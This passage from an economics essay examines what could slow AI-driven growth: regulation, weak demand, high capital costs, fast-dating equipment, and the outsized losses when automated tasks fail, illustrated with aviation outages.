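Binder replies that countries which allow robots will soon be richer than their neighbours. This argument works well for traded goods, such as solar panels and chips, but less well for housing or child care, since a town can block new homes for decades without losing customers to foreign builders. Larger gains would also give voters a stronger reason to change the rules, but people who benefit from the existing rules would have more to lose.

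### Weak demand

Companies might still find enough customers if AI replaced most workers, even though wages made up about 65% of US business income on average between 1950 and 2023. The money companies stopped paying in wages would go to their owners as profit or to customers through lower prices. Owners who spent their profits would keep demand up directly, while those who saved could finance new factories and laboratories, which need steel, robots and chips.

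If people want to save more than companies want to invest, sales fall and factories stand idle, as in an ordinary recession. Governments could respond by taxing profits and giving the money to households. Jones points out that if AI transforms everything, there will be an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. Governments might act too late or do too little, so weak demand could delay a speed-up for years, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent limit.

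Demand also affects which technologies companies develop. A company can recover the cost of trials for a common disease's drug only if many patients, or their governments, can afford the drug. If a few owners received nearly all income, research might concentrate on what they want to buy and on machines that make other machines.

### The cost of capital

Fast growth requires investment, and people invest only if the return makes it worth spending less today. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of an economy in which machines can fully replace workers. In such an economy, output can keep growing through saving alone, because each new machine adds as much as the last. The growth rate depends on the share of income people save.

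A standard formula describes that choice:

growth in consumption = (return on investment − impatience) ÷ preference for steady consumption

Suppose new factories earn 100% a year and people are impatient enough to want at least a 1% return. If their preference for steady consumption has a strength of 1, consumption grows about 99% a year. If it has a strength of 2, meaning they more strongly dislike being poor now and rich later, consumption grows about 50% a year (own calculation, using continuous rates). These preferences slow growth in this example but don't come close to stopping it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's interactive model of computing power, algorithms and automation, lets users explore how such forces interact.

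High returns also make slow projects harder to fund. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 61 cents today. At 50%, it is worth less than two cents. Investors would prefer factories that pay off within months to a ten-year drug trial or a new kind of power station. This would draw money away from the research that takes longest and that AI speeds up least. Governments and charities could still pay for it, as they already do for much basic science.

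### Equipment that dates quickly

A company that buys a machine loses money if a better one arrives before the first has paid for itself. The next table shows how quickly a new machine must earn back its price, assuming that equipment of a given quality ordinarily gets 5% cheaper a year, wear reduces its value by 10% a year, and the interest rate is 5% (own calculations).

| Pace | Price of an equally good machine a year later, if $100 now | Time to earn back the price |
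|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 | 5 years |
| 10 | $61 | 18 months |
| 100 | 67 cents | 10 weeks |

Many investments would still make sense if technology advanced by ten years per year, but few would at a hundred. At that faster pace, a buyer could often save money by waiting a month, and a chip factory that takes three years to build would be obsolete before it opened. But if everyone waited, manufacturers would sell fewer machines and learn less from making them.

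Companies can avoid some of these losses by keeping old machines that still earn more than they cost to run, and by improving robots with new software instead of replacing their bodies.

Old machines would also keep their value until better ones were available in large numbers. If factories could make only a few of the latest robots, companies would still buy last month's model. The speed of production would then limit both how quickly equipment becomes outdated and how quickly the economy benefits from new designs.

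### When automation fails

Weak links also mean that a failure in a few tasks can lower output far more than an equally large improvement raises it. Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) takes two figures from Jones and Tonetti's work. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The fall would be 39% at an elasticity of 0.3 (own calculation), so the 68% figure is another sign that the newest version of Jones and Tonetti's work uses 0.2.

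Neely gives two examples from November 2026. A newly installed router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data and grounded flights across the country. Days later, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights while crews did the work by hand.

The 68% overstates what would happen in most real failures, because companies keep spare stock and can move people to the broken step. Moving people works only while someone still knows how to do the work, and Neely argues that people lose those skills because automation works so well. Backup systems could help, but companies have to build and test them before they can safely rely on the new technology. An airline that replaced its main systems every few weeks, to keep up with a pace of 100, would have very little time to find out how each one fails.
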